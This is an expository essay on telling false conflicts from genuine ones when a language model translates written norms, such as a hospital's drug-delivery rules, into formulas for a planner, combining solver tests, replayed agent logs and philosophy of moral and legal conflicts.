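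Changing the order of the questions can reduce this bias. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models rejected fewer correct programs when they listed what the text required before looking for each requirement in the code. For norms, the reviewer could list each sentence's conditions and exceptions without being told that the solver had found a conflict, so it wouldn't be trying to rescue a plan. The planner could also include a few formulas from outside the conflicting set, so that being selected for review doesn't suggest that something is wrong.

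Any proposed repair should quote the words that justify it, and a program should confirm that the rulebook contains them. This would block the invented exception to R2, since no sentence in the rulebook mentions a robot that is already out. It wouldn't block a real quotation applied to the wrong rule. For example, a model could quote "except in an emergency" from R1 to justify removing R3's requirement for the pharmacist's approval. The reviewer must therefore also check that the quoted words apply to the rule the repair would change.

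## Testing the rules against known cases

A reviewer can also test formulas without reading them, by applying them to cases where the correct verdict is known. If the formulas forbid an action known to comply with the rules, at least one formula or background fact is wrong, even if the formulas seem to match the text.

If a plan is known to comply with the written norms and the facts are right, any formula that excludes the plan is too strict. If the plan also fits the situation in which the solver found a conflict, the conflict is spurious, because the norms allow at least one plan in that situation. If a formula excludes a complying plan from a different situation, that formula is wrong, but a different formula may be causing the conflict.

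Known cases can also identify the faulty formulas. In the earlier example, R1 lacked its exception and R3 required every pharmacist's approval, but R2 seemed to be at fault because it was part of both conflicts. The pharmacy knows it is acceptable for the robot to leave at minute 0 with one pharmacist's approval and no second signature, and to arrive at minute 4. A program can test each formula separately on this plan. The plan violates R1 and R3 but satisfies R2 and R4, so this single case exposes both errors and gives no reason to suspect R2. Checking a finished plan is also much easier than searching for one, so a program can run thousands of cases.

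The verdicts must come from a source other than the formulas, such as a pharmacist or an audit. It also matters whether the pharmacist is judging the text of the rules or their intent. Suppose the text forbids a plan, but the pharmacist approves it because the rule writers obviously meant to allow it. If the formulas reject that plan, the rejection points to a drafting fault, and the translation may be fine.

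### Three test cases for R1

R1 requires a second signature for controlled drugs, except in an emergency. In each of these cases, the robot leaves with a pharmacist's approval but without a second signature:

- Case A: morphine for an emergency. R1 must allow this.
- Case B: morphine for a routine order. R1 must refuse this.
- Case C: paracetamol, which is not a controlled drug, for a routine order. R1 must allow this.

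| Formula for R1 | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Exception dropped | refused (wrong) | refused | allowed |
| Signature required only in emergencies | refused (wrong) | allowed (wrong) | allowed |
| Every drug needs a signature, except in an emergency | allowed | refused | refused (wrong) |
| Rule missing | allowed | allowed (wrong) | allowed |

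Cases A and C are the ones that matter for false conflicts because they catch formulas that are too strict. Case B is still needed, because without it the easiest way to pass the tests would be to delete R1.

The tester should describe each case in the terms of the original record. If the tester enters emergency(o) as a fact in case A, the test can't show that the model has defined "emergency" as "cardiac arrest". If the tester instead enters an urgent order for a patient with a broken leg, the program has to work out whether the order is an emergency, and it will fail to classify it as one.

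Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks let users write test cases in ordinary language. Each test contains a possible chatbot answer, the result the user expects, and optionally the question. For example, a user could expect the system to reject the claim that a full-time employee with three months' service is eligible for leave. The merged leave rule discussed earlier would fail this test. The service can also generate scenarios from the rules. The user decides whether each scenario should be possible, and the service uses the answers to suggest changes to the rules. A language model also translates the written tests, so when one fails, the user should check the test's translation before changing the rule.

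### Replaying recorded work

Organizations often have records of past work that can supply many cases at once. Yu and colleagues recorded an agent working with no enforced rules. They then took the conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes and replayed them against the rules their system had compiled. For each rule-tool pair, they counted how many of the agent's calls the rule would have blocked. The replay doesn't use a language model.

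One rule for the telephone company reversed the policy's meaning by banning payment requests while a bill is overdue, yet it had passed every structural check. In successful conversations, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%). About half of those conversations included a payment request, so the rule would have interfered with much of the agent's legitimate work.

The model had attached the same condition to a second tool, which resumes service on a phone line. There it prevents the agent from resuming a line while a bill is overdue, and it blocked none of the 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this useful restriction too, so Yu and colleagues repair one rule-and-tool pair at a time. Their program can detach the faulty pair, but the repair is then incomplete, because the policy still requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before asking for payment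 and no formula enforces this any longer.

The program flags a pair if it refuses at least 90% of the calls. A threshold of 100% would have missed the payment rule, because two of the 49 calls got through. It might even have flagged the rule on a small sample and then cleared it as the sample grew.

None of the 40 pairs for the airline and the online retailer reached a 90% refusal rate. The highest rate was for the airline's confirmation rule, which refused 5 of 6 bookings. This rule requires the user to say "yes" to each change, and the unguarded agent often made two changes after a single "yes". When the rules were in force, the agent could ask again, and its success rate on the airline's tasks did not fall. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove an error, because the agent may have another way to reach the goal. A planner has a conflict only when every way to reach the goal is refused.

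A rule can also be wrong when it refuses a low share of calls. The faulty basic economy rule refused 15 cabin changes, only 35% of the 43 calls to the airline's flight-change tool in successful conversations. Yu and colleagues identified four of the 15 as false refusals. A language model reviewed the other 11 and objected to those changes for unrelated reasons, such as how the agent had presented the price.

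A rule with a missing exception will probably refuse only a small share of legitimate cases, because exceptions cover unusual ones. Suppose the hospital sends out 1,000 controlled drugs in a year, 50 of them unsigned in emergencies and the rest properly signed. Without its exception, R1 would refuse only 5% of these legitimate departures. A 90% threshold would miss this error, but it suits a first screening of a whole rulebook. When a planner investigates a particular conflict, only the rules in the minimal conflicting set matter, so someone can read every recorded refusal by those rules.

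### Actions that the rules must allow

Vatsa and colleagues use a more general form of the same test. For each floor in their AutoCedar system, a solver checks a whole class of required requests at once. In the musician's album example, one floor covers every case where a member of the album's band downloads a track that isn't under embargo. If the policy denies any such download, the solver returns one as a counterexample. In a run on the requirements for CyberChair, a conference management system, the first draft of the policy did not let a reviewer read their own submitted review. The second draft passed all 79 checks.

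AutoCedar's advance search for contradictory requirements matters because a prohibition overrides any permission in the Cedar language. If one sentence allowed a request and another denied it, the finished policy would deny it, and nobody would learn of the conflict.

A simpler test checks each translated condition on its own before a reviewer sees it. The solver confirms that the condition allows at least one request but not every request. A condition that allows nothing would block the action, and one that allows everything would have no effect. These two checks catch only conditions that are wrong under every reading. R1 without its exception would pass both, since it allows signed orders and refuses unsigned orders for controlled drugs.

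The floors come from the model's translations, so they can be wrong, as they were in most of the faulty AutoCedar policies described earlier. If the model misses R1's exception, a floor calculated from its translation won't include unsigned morphine in an emergency, but one that a pharmacist writes from experience probably will.

Some tasks in Vatsa and colleagues' benchmark include a weaker requirement that the policy allow at least one request from a given set, though it may refuse the others. This suits planners well because staff can often be sure that some acceptable way to deliver a drug exists without knowing which plan the robot should choose. A hospital could require that at least one permitted plan exist for every common type of order.

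### Situations that a solver can construct

Records contain only past situations, but a solver can construct new ones. Feng and colleagues do this for SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless ...".

One check tests whether the rules make a stated purpose impossible to achieve. For example, one rule requires a care robot to call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall. Another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The two rules are consistent, but together they force the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying with the user for at least 30 minutes, the robot cannot satisfy both the rules and the purpose. The solver can find this problem only if someone has written the purpose down.

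A second check looks for situations where a conflict has become inevitable. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three events, A, B and C. One rule requires C within five hours of B, and the other forbids C for ten hours after A. If A happens at hour 1 and B at hour 2, C must happen by hour 7 but is forbidden until hour 11. If B happens at hour 7 instead, C can still follow at hour 12. The solver returns the sequence of events that leads to the conflict, so people can discuss a specific case.

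This kind of search can find the missing exception in R1 before the robot makes its first delivery. The solver might construct an emergency order for morphine when the second signatory is ten minutes away. The designer can then ask a pharmacist what the robot should do in this situation. If the pharmacist says it may leave at once under the emergency exception, that answer is a new known case, and the formula that forbids leaving is wrong. If the pharmacist can't think of any action that complies with the rules, the conflict may be real. When a running planner reports an infeasible order, it already has such a situation and can send staff the same question.

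Results also depend on which relations between events the solver is given. In another example from the same paper, a low battery requires a robot both to mute its notifications and to send the user a warning. A solver that treats these as unrelated finds no conflict, although a muted robot can't deliver a warning. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to suggest such relations, used a program to remove logically inconsistent suggestions, and asked the people who wrote the rules to check the rest. That last check is important for planners because if the model wrongly suggests that two actions exclude each other, the test itself will produce a false conflict.

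The paper also recommends resolving conflicts before checking whether a purpose is reachable. The reachability check covers only behavior that obeys all the rules, so it leaves out every situation in which they conflict.

### Why a high block rate proves little

All these tests need cases in which the rules should allow an action. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, show what happens without such cases. They used MedAgentBench, a test in which agents look up and change electronic medical records. It has no safety policy of its own, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, had created one with 88 rules and programmed checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro translate this policy into Cedar, and they replayed recorded runs against the translation.

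The agent tried to change a record in 89 of 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks without safeguards, and the generated rules blocked all 89. In 86 other runs with attempted changes, Hong and colleagues' checks had been active and had left no violations of their 23 rules, but the generated rules still blocked 85 of these runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to better coverage of the policy. They may be right, because an agent can obey the 23 rules and still break some of the other 65.

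The block rate can't confirm this explanation, because overly broad rules produce the same result. Let v be the share of runs that really break the policy. If the rules block a share d of those runs and a share f of the compliant ones, the overall block rate is

b = vd + (1 − v)f.

The rules blocked all 89 runs, so b is 100%. Unless every run broke the policy, f is also 100%, because the rules blocked the compliant runs too. A one-line policy that forbids all changes to medical records would also have blocked all 89 runs.

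Judging by the printed rules, both explanations may be partly true. Two rules were triggered most often, 416 times each. They require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing a record. The policy requires this too, so those refusals may well be right.

Two other rules omit exceptions. The policy lets an agent repeat an entry if the user confirms that a new one is intended, and retry a failed change if the agent can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. According to comments in the code, the recordings contain no such confirmations, so the generated rules forbid all repeats and retries. Replaying the recordings can't reveal these omissions, which would cause false conflicts in a hospital where staff do give such confirmations.

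Another two rules, as printed, accept a nonurgent request only if its priority is left blank. The first, which a language model copied from Hong and colleagues' software, requires any stated priority to be "stat", the medical term for "immediately". The second forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. One test case with a referral marked as routine would have revealed the problem. According to a comment, an earlier version of the second rule contradicted the policy by forbidding "stat" even when the user had asked for urgency.

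The researchers could distinguish good coverage from excessive strictness by having a clinician mark which of the 89 runs complied with the policy, then reporting separate block rates for compliant and noncompliant runs. Measuring how many tasks the agent still completes also helps. Hong and colleagues measured this on three benchmarks, including MedAgentBench, and found that their handwritten checks prevented violations while task success stayed the same or improved. Mondl and colleagues measured only coverage, although they warn that developers may switch off protections that are too restrictive.

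Task success rates can also make strict rules look better than they are if many tasks require no action. When Yu and colleagues enforced their airline rules on an agent that used Llama-3.3-70B, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the agent succeeded in 117 of the 250 conversations and made only 28 changes across all 250. At least three quarters of the successes therefore involved no change, and a system that refused every change could have achieved those. The success rate on tasks that require a change would be more informative.

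### What the records can't settle

A successful run can still violate the policy, because the online retailer's benchmark gives credit for the right final result. Yu and colleagues counted violations in 52 of the 239 successful runs without enforced rules. Most of these were second changes after a single "yes", which a more lenient reading of the policy would permit. A tester who treated all 239 runs as compliant would conclude that the confirmation rule was too strict and might weaken it without good reason. Someone has to confirm that the policy allowed a recorded action before counting its refusal as evidence against a formula.

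The test setting can also make a sound rule look wrong. Yu and colleagues' policy for a simulated bank at first required the user to confirm each change separately. A real customer could do this, but the simulated user gives one instruction and never answers questions. The rule therefore blocked legitimate work, and the researchers replaced it.

Records reflect habits as well as rules. Suppose the hospital's staff have always waited for a second signature, even in emergencies. The records then contain no unsigned emergency deliveries, so an R1 without its exception passes the replay perfectly. If the staff instead often skip the second signature on routine orders, a correct R1 will block many recorded deliveries and look faulty. Some actions may not appear in the records at all. The airline's confirmation rule also covers the tool that issues compensation certificates, but no successful run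 used that tool, so Yu and colleagues report no verdict for that rule and tool.

Even when the records are accurate, a sample of them can miss rare situations. In the earlier example, 50 of the hospital's 10,000 yearly orders were emergency orders for controlled drugs. The chance that a random sample of 100 orders would include none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If genuine conflicts arise on only 10 orders a year, even a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 37% of the time. Testers therefore need to construct such cases, using a solver or the help of experienced staff.

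When a genuine conflict does appear in the records, it may mislead the tester. Suppose two emergency orders came in together, and the log shows one drug arriving at minute 4 and the other at minute 12. The second drug was seven minutes late, which violated R2, but no plan could have complied with the rules. Both patients recovered, so someone marked the run as a success. A tester who takes that label as proof that the rules allowed the delay will conclude that R2's formula is too strict and add an exception that the hospital never approved.

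## When the text is silent: unwritten exceptions and real dilemmas

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed that every formula matches its sentence, but the solver still finds no plan. In this hospital's rulebook, R1 has no exception: "A controlled drug needs a second signature before it leaves the pharmacy." An emergency order for morphine comes in. The second signatory is ten minutes away, but R2 allows only five.

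Earlier, this case illustrated a drafting fault, on the assumption that the hospital meant to exempt emergencies and forgot to write it down. A planner doesn't know what the hospital meant. Every pharmacist may take the exception for granted, in which case a correct translation includes it and the conflict is spurious. Or the hospital may have wanted a second signature even in emergencies, because it expected a signatory to be at the counter at all times, in which case the conflict is genuine. R1 has the same words in all three cases, so the planner needs evidence from outside the sentence.

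### Unwritten conditions and overridden duties

W. D. Ross discusses a similar problem with promises in his lecture *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*. In one example, a sick musician promises to put a new string on another sick musician's violin by five o'clock, but at a quarter to five the owner is dying. Ross thinks the first musician can leave the string off without breaking his promise, because both men had assumed the owner would be well enough to play. But if he had promised the string to make up for breaking the old one, he would still owe it to the owner's heirs. The same words can therefore have different unwritten conditions, depending on why someone said them.

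Ross also says that such a condition counts if the other person would have accepted it had the promiser thought to state it at the time. It is dangerous to allow conditions that the promiser adds in secret or makes up later out of self-interest. He notes that governments wanting to break a treaty can usually say truthfully that circumstances have changed.

Under this test, R1 implicitly included an emergency exception if the pharmacists and managers would have agreed at once to add "except in an emergency" when the hospital adopted the rule. A planner that adds the exception only after the solver returns "unsat" is more like the promiser who makes up a condition later, so the exception needs better evidence than the fact that there is no valid plan without it.

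Sometimes a duty does apply, but another duty matters more. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) calls something a *prima facie* duty if it would be our actual duty without other morally significant considerations. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, I may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. I still have a prima facie duty to keep the promise, but the duty to help overrides it. Ross offers no general principle for deciding which duty prevails. We have to study the situation until we reach a considered opinion, which is never certain.

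The two accounts lead to different formulas for R1. If R1 has an unwritten exception, the planner should add ¬emergency(o) to the formula, and the morphine needs no signature. If R2 overrides R1, the formula is already right, and the planner violates it to follow R2. The hospital may then still have an obligation, such as getting a second signature after the delivery.

Ross's critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge complained that nobody could ever prove such judgments inconsistent, because a defender can always answer that the other duty seemed stronger this time. Ross replied that the verdicts can differ because the acts do. Keeping a promise can be right when it does a little harm to someone else and wrong when it does more. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but a planner can calculate little from it. Ross comes closest to a formula when he treats a promised benefit as *n* times as binding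 as an unpromised one, where *n* is greater than 1, but he adds that nobody can give *n* a very definite value.

### Making a rule more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson considered this kind of weighing arbitrary, and in 1990 he proposed *specifying* norms instead. Many conflicts, he argued, disappear once we spell out in more detail what each norm requires. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, lists Richardson's three conditions for one norm to specify another:

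1. Everything that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one, when both are read as absolute.
2. The new norm adds substantive details, such as who, when, where or how, and doesn't merely create an exception.
3. The details are relevant to the old norm.

In an example from Furlan, once patients can no longer decide for themselves, the general duty to respect their autonomy becomes a duty to follow the wishes they recorded while competent.

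Adding "except in an emergency" to R1 fails the first two conditions. If the robot carries emergency morphine without a second signature, it satisfies the new rule but not the old one, and the added words only create an exception. The first condition also requires every specified norm to be at least as strong as the original, and, as shown earlier, strengthening formulas can only rule out plans. So if a planner treats the original norms as strict formulas and no plan satisfies them, specifying them further can't help.

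Specification is useful when a strict formula is only one way of filling in a broader norm. Suppose the hospital's text requires staff to "keep controlled drugs secure", and the language model translated this as a requirement for a second signature. A locked box that records every opening might also keep the drugs secure. A formula that requires the signature for routine orders and the box for emergencies would satisfy the broader norm, and the robot could leave at minute 0. Richardson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* that we can revise a principle by making it more abstract as well as more specific. The planner does both here by returning to the broader norm and then specifying it differently. It can't do this if the hospital itself chose the second signature.

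Furlan objects that specification depends on an earlier decision about which norm should give way. If the hospital exempted emergencies from R1, the morphine would arrive at minute 4. If it instead changed R2 so that the five minutes start when the second signatory signs, the morphine would arrive at minute 14. Both changes remove the conflict, and greater detail alone is no reason to prefer either.

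### How lawyers reconcile clashing rules

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what a rule against vehicles in a park forbids. The rule clearly excludes cars, but whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. As Furlan explains, Hart thought that language always leaves rules with an "open texture", so people need judgment to apply them. The formula ∀v. vehicle(v) → ¬enters(v) has the same uncertainty, because someone must still decide which things count as vehicles.

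An ambulance that enters the park to reach an injured child raises a different problem. It is clearly a vehicle, so if it may enter, the rule must have an unwritten exception. A translator could get the right answer by declaring that ambulances aren't vehicles, but the formula would then also let ambulance drivers use the park as a shortcut when there is no emergency. R1 is like the ambulance case because morphine is clearly a controlled drug.

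Courts sometimes recognize unwritten exceptions. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), prosecutors charged a sheriff with obstructing the mail because he arrested a mail carrier who was wanted for murder. The law had no written exception for arrests, but the US Supreme Court held that it did not cover this one. Lawyers generally prefer a reading under which two laws are consistent.

Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, give an example in which one norm requires ships to assist anyone in danger in area X and another forbids the same ships to enter area X. Because the duty to assist names the area, it would make sense to read an unwritten exception for rescues into the ban. But if the ban exists to protect crews from mines in the area, that purpose would count against the exception.

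When no such reading is available, many legal systems give priority to the rule from the higher authority, the later rule or the more specific rule. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio called a clash an *apparent* antinomy if these criteria resolve it, and a *real* antinomy if none of them applies or they favor different rules. Suppose that in January the hospital exempts emergency morphine from the second signature, and in June it issues a general rule that every controlled drug needs one. The criteria favor different rules here, because the January rule is more specific but the June rule is later.

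If a legal system includes a priority rule, a formalization that omits it is incomplete, and a clash that the rule would have resolved is spurious. The defeasible logics described earlier can express such priorities. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) prove that a logic of this kind yields the common strategies for resolving conflicts in multi-agent systems.

None of the three criteria helps with R1 and R2, because the same hospital issued them on the same day and neither is more specific than the other. For Bobbio this would be a real antinomy, even if every pharmacist knows that R1 was never meant for emergencies. A real antinomy in his sense can still be a drafting fault or have a solution in accepted practice, so his "real" does not mean the same as "genuine" does here.

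Another classification, by H. Hamner Hill, shows which conflicts a solver can miss. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, describe its three types:

| Type | What happens | Hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | Nobody can fulfill both duties | R1 requires a signature that makes R2's deadline impossible |
| Collision | One norm defeats the purpose of another without a logical contradiction | A memo lets staff send emergency drugs unsigned, but R1 forbids it |
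| Competition | The norms come from different systems | A hospital rule clashes with national drug law |

A solver that searches for a plan obeying every norm detects a clash only when no such plan exists. In the collision, staff can obey R1 by always getting the signature and never using the permission, so the solver finds a plan and misses the clash. Hill's solution is to test a permission twice, once assuming that someone uses it, which reveals the clash, and once assuming that nobody does.

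Finding the memo would also help with the original problem, in which an emergency makes it impossible to obey both R1 and R2. The memo would be evidence that the hospital had already accepted an exception. That evidence would be much weaker if R1 only repeats national law, because a hospital can't exempt itself from national law.

People may also see a conflict where a solver finds none. Aires and colleagues classify two contract clauses as conflicting because one requires a company to supply a prototype by May 1 and the other requires the same prototype by June 12. Delivery in April satisfies both, so a solver would report no conflict, but a lawyer would suspect that one of the dates is a mistake.

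### Obligations that nobody can fulfill together

The two simultaneous emergencies are different, because the robot can deliver either order on time but not both. Greenspan (1983) discusses an almost identical example from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which a doctor can save only one of two patients who need help equally. Marcus holds that the doctor has a real obligation to save each of them, so one obligation will go unmet. The doctor's problem isn't merely uncertainty about which patient has the stronger claim.

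Marcus denied that such dilemmas show that a moral code is inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if people can obey all of them in at least one possible world. R2 passes this test because the hospital could have had a second robot, or the orders could have come in an hour apart. The clash therefore doesn't show that R2 is badly written. A single rule can also produce such a clash. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a guard forces a mother, Sophie, to choose which of her two children will live, and the same moral precept requires her to save each child.

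Bernard Williams defended a similar view with the example of Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon his fleet's expedition. Fives (2024) explains that the example assumes Agamemnon would do something wrong whatever he chose, and would be left with regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams thought rationality requires us to regard conflicts between beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but does not require us to regard ethical conflicts that way.

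This contrast applies to planners too. Two norms may both be right even when they conflict, but if one record gives the trip to the surgical ward as four minutes and another gives it as six, at least one record is wrong. A planner that treats "unsat" as proof of a faulty formula is therefore treating norms as if they were beliefs about the world.

Other philosophers reject genuine dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) points out that accepting them means giving up some very plausible principles of standard deontic logic, and argues that an adequate moral theory must rule them out. The problem is easy to derive. Let A be delivering the first order on time, let B be delivering the second on time, and let O mean "the robot ought to":

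1. O(A) and O(B).
2. The robot can't do both A and B.
3. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A ∧ B).
4. If O(A ∧ B), then the robot can do both A and B.

Together, 1 and 3 imply that the robot ought to deliver both orders on time, and 4 then implies that it can, which contradicts 2. People who think real dilemmas exist reject 3 or 4. Their opponents reject 1, perhaps because they think the robot has to deliver only *one* of the orders on time.

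A solver builds in something like the third premise, because it looks for a single plan that satisfies every norm. An "unsat" result means that no such plan exists, but it doesn't show which obligations hold. A planner doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute. R2 is the hospital's rule, and the hospital may want to count every late emergency delivery as a breach, even when nobody could have prevented it.

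Genuine conflicts can also be easy to resolve. The encyclopedia's *Moral Reasoning* entry defines a dilemma as a conflict in which neither obligation overrides the other. If one of the two emergencies is a cardiac arrest and the other a painful but stable fracture, most staff would know which order to send first. The second order still arrives at minute 12 and violates R2, so the conflict is genuine but not a dilemma.

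### The argument that every conflict is spurious

If rules can have unwritten exceptions, one might wonder whether any conflict is genuine. The argument that none is goes as follows:

1. When norms are infeasible, every available plan violates at least one formula.
2. For any plan and any formula it violates, someone can write a new formula that makes an exception for exactly that plan in exactly that situation.
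3. If every violated formula gets such an exception, the plan satisfies all the formulas and the conflict disappears.
4. No written rule states all its exceptions, so any of the new exceptions could have been part of the rule all along.
5. A translation that leaves out part of a rule's meaning is wrong.
6. A conflict that disappears under a correct translation is spurious.

Every conflict would then be spurious, and the distinction between false and genuine conflicts would be empty.

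The first three premises are logically true. If φ is the formula, s the situation and p the plan, the new formula is φ ∨ (s ∧ p), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The fifth premise is hard to deny, and the sixth is a definition.

The fourth premise is mistaken because a rule can have some unwritten exceptions without having every exception that anyone can think of. It is plausible that rules have some. Ross notes that conversation would be very tedious if people stated every condition of their promises, and Furlan quotes the philosopher John McDowell's view that even a careful code will give the wrong result in some cases if people apply it mechanically. The dying violinist's friend is excused because both men had assumed the owner would be able to play, but he wouldn't be excused for finding something better to do that afternoon.

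An unwritten exception therefore needs support in the text, in the rule's purpose or in accepted practice. It isn't justified just because it would make a plan possible. Richardson's third condition similarly excludes irrelevant additions. Deciding what counts as support still takes judgment, but Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that judgment is unavoidable in ethics and law and isn't arbitrary as long as it stays within the demands of principles.

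Every hospital rule is supposed to help patients, so that purpose could support any exception that helps a patient. It is therefore better to consider the purpose of the particular rule. A second signature protects against theft and wrong doses, and these risks don't go away in an emergency. R1's purpose gives the emergency exception little support, so the case for it must come mainly from R2 and from practice.

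The case for an unwritten emergency exception to R1 could be strong. Suppose the signatory's office was already ten minutes away when the hospital wrote the rules. Read literally, R1 and R2 could then never both be obeyed for an emergency order of a controlled drug, and the hospital probably wouldn't have wanted that. Suppose also that pharmacists openly log unsigned emergency orders and the hospital's auditors accept them. Any competent pharmacist would then read R1 as having the exception, so a formula without it is a mistranslation and the conflict is false. But if the only evidence is a private note in which the rules' authors regret leaving out the exception, readers of the rulebook couldn't have known about it, and the conflict is a drafting fault.

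Other evidence would favor a genuine conflict. The signatory may have sat at the counter until last month, so that R1 and R2 were easy to obey together and began to clash only when the signatory's office moved. Another rule in the same book may include the words "except in an emergency", which would suggest that the authors left them out of R1 on purpose.

The two simultaneous emergencies are a harder test than they seem, because R2 could plausibly have the unwritten condition "if possible". Ross himself says that if a book is destroyed, someone who promised to return it no longer has a duty to do so. With this condition, R2 becomes:

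∀o. (emergency(o) ∧ the robot can deliver o by minute 5) → arrive(o) ≤ 5

But the robot *can* deliver either order by minute 5 if it delivers it first. The condition holds for both orders, so both deadlines still apply and the solver still returns "unsat".

The more generous exception mentioned earlier, for a robot that is already out, would remove the conflict, but it would excuse whichever delivery the planner chose to make second. Nothing in the text supports it, and R2's purpose counts against it because the second patient needs the drug just as urgently. If staff file an incident report whenever this happens, they also treat the late delivery as a breach in accepted practice. The only reason to add the exception is to make a plan possible, so the conflict is genuine.

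### Signs of a genuine conflict

A shortage created by the situation is one useful sign of a genuine conflict. If a second robot would make the norms feasible, and competent readers agree that every formula matches its text, the conflict probably comes from the situation. But a mistranslation can look like a shortage. When the language model wrote R3 so that every pharmacist must approve each order, the robot seemed to be waiting for an absent pharmacist. Calling in that pharmacist would have made the formulas feasible, although the written rule never required their approval. Genuine conflicts can also occur without a shortage, as when a doctor has promised a patient confidentiality but has a duty to warn someone the patient threatens.

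A conflict that persists under every supportable reading is stronger evidence that the rules really conflict. A program can test this by translating each reading of the clashing rules and running the solver on every combination. Three rules with two supportable readings each give 2³ = 8 combinations. If the rules clash in all eight, no choice between these readings will produce a plan. If some combination is satisfiable, the program should test it again with the rest of the rulebook.

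The Utah provision mentioned earlier is a counterexample. No reading could resolve its conflict, but the conflict was a drafting error, because the legislature almost certainly did not mean to pass a law that nobody could apply. Wrong facts, such as the mistaken six-minute trip described earlier, can also produce a conflict that remains however the rules are read.

A conflict is also more likely to be genuine if competent people agree that something is lost either way, especially if they give their opinions separately and before hearing the solver's result. In the two emergencies, a pharmacist and a ward nurse would probably both say that one patient has to wait too long.

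But people can regret an outcome even when no norms conflict. Suppose the rulebook also has a rule for simultaneous emergencies that requires the more serious order to arrive within five minutes and the other within fifteen. The robot can deliver them at minutes 4 and 12 and comply with every norm, although the second patient is in pain for longer than anyone would like. If the language model left this rule out of the formalization, the solver would report a conflict and the staff would agree that one patient suffers either way, but the conflict would be false.

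## Deciding whether to repair, ask or relax

After an infeasible verdict, a planner should first repair any wrong translations, then ask about faults in the text, and relax a norm only as a last resort.

### An ordered procedure

The planner first makes sure that the solver's answer was "unsat" and not "unknown", and that the facts don't contradict each other. It then follows six steps:

| Step | Who may approve the result | What to record |
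| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find all the minimal conflicting sets | Nobody needs to | The situation, the formulas, the sets, and whether the search finished |
| 2. Compare each formula in them with its text | Someone who knows the rules, such as a pharmacist | The sentence, the formula and the reviewer's verdict |
| 3. Test the formulas on known cases | The person who vouches for the cases | Each case, with the expected and actual results |
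| 4. Repair the wrong formulas and solve again | The reviewer from step 2, but not the model that wrote the formula | The old and new formulas, and the words that justify the change |
| 5. Send drafting faults to the rules' authors | The authors | The question, the answer and any new text |
| 6. Relax a norm if a conflict remains | Someone with authority over that norm | The norm, the order, the size of the breach and the reason |

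There can be too many minimal conflicting sets to list, so the planner may have to stop step 1 early. Solving again in step 4 will reveal any conflict missed in step 1. The planner should also rerun the known cases after each repair. This would reveal, for example, that someone had deleted R1.

Repairs should come before relaxations even when the conflict is genuine. Suppose two emergency orders for morphine come in together and the model has dropped R1's exception. If the hospital relaxes R2 straight away, the robot waits ten minutes for the second signatory and delivers the drugs at minutes 14 and 22, both late. If someone repairs R1 first, the drugs arrive at minutes 4 and 12, so only the second delivery is late, which was unavoidable.

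### Who may approve a change

Anyone who knows the rules can approve a repair, but a relaxation needs approval from someone with authority over them. For example, any competent pharmacist can check whether R1 contains the words "except in an emergency", but if it doesn't, the pharmacist may have no right to waive the second signature.

In AutoCedar, the system for writing access policies, a person or a language model can approve the translations. Vatsa and colleagues also have a procedure for disagreements about how a document's sentences fit together. If a human reviewer still objects after three rounds, the run stops and reports the open objections. If the reviewer is a language model, a model from another family judges the objections instead. This is faster, but different models can misread a sentence in the same way, so a hospital should probably have a person check the clashing formulas.

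The agent must not be able to invent an approval. Yu and colleagues' system takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock a payment by asserting that the user has agreed to it. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again if that attempt fails. Relaxations could work the same way, so that permission to deliver one order late applies only to that order.

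Yu and colleagues' compiler also writes a report of every rule it rejects or repairs. If someone later edits the rules by hand, the system repeats most of its checks when it loads them. A hospital needs the same protection, because a hurried repair can introduce a new error.

### What the wrong choice does to the hospital

Suppose again that R1 has lost its exception and that the planner responds by dropping R1. The emergency morphine arrives at minute 4, so the decision looks like a success. But if the hospital makes 1,000 deliveries of controlled drugs a year and 50 of them are emergencies, dropping R1 lets all 1,000 leave without a second signature, whereas repairing it would have exempted only the 50 emergencies.

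The planner could instead waive R1 for one order at a time. Routine orders would stay protected, but the log would record 50 breaches a year that never happened. A manager who trusts the log might forbid a practice that the rules allow.

If the planner relaxes R2 instead, the robot waits for the signatory and the morphine arrives at minute 14, ten minutes later than the written rules allowed. A planner that removes as few norms as possible can easily make this mistake, because a correct deadline may appear in several false conflicts.

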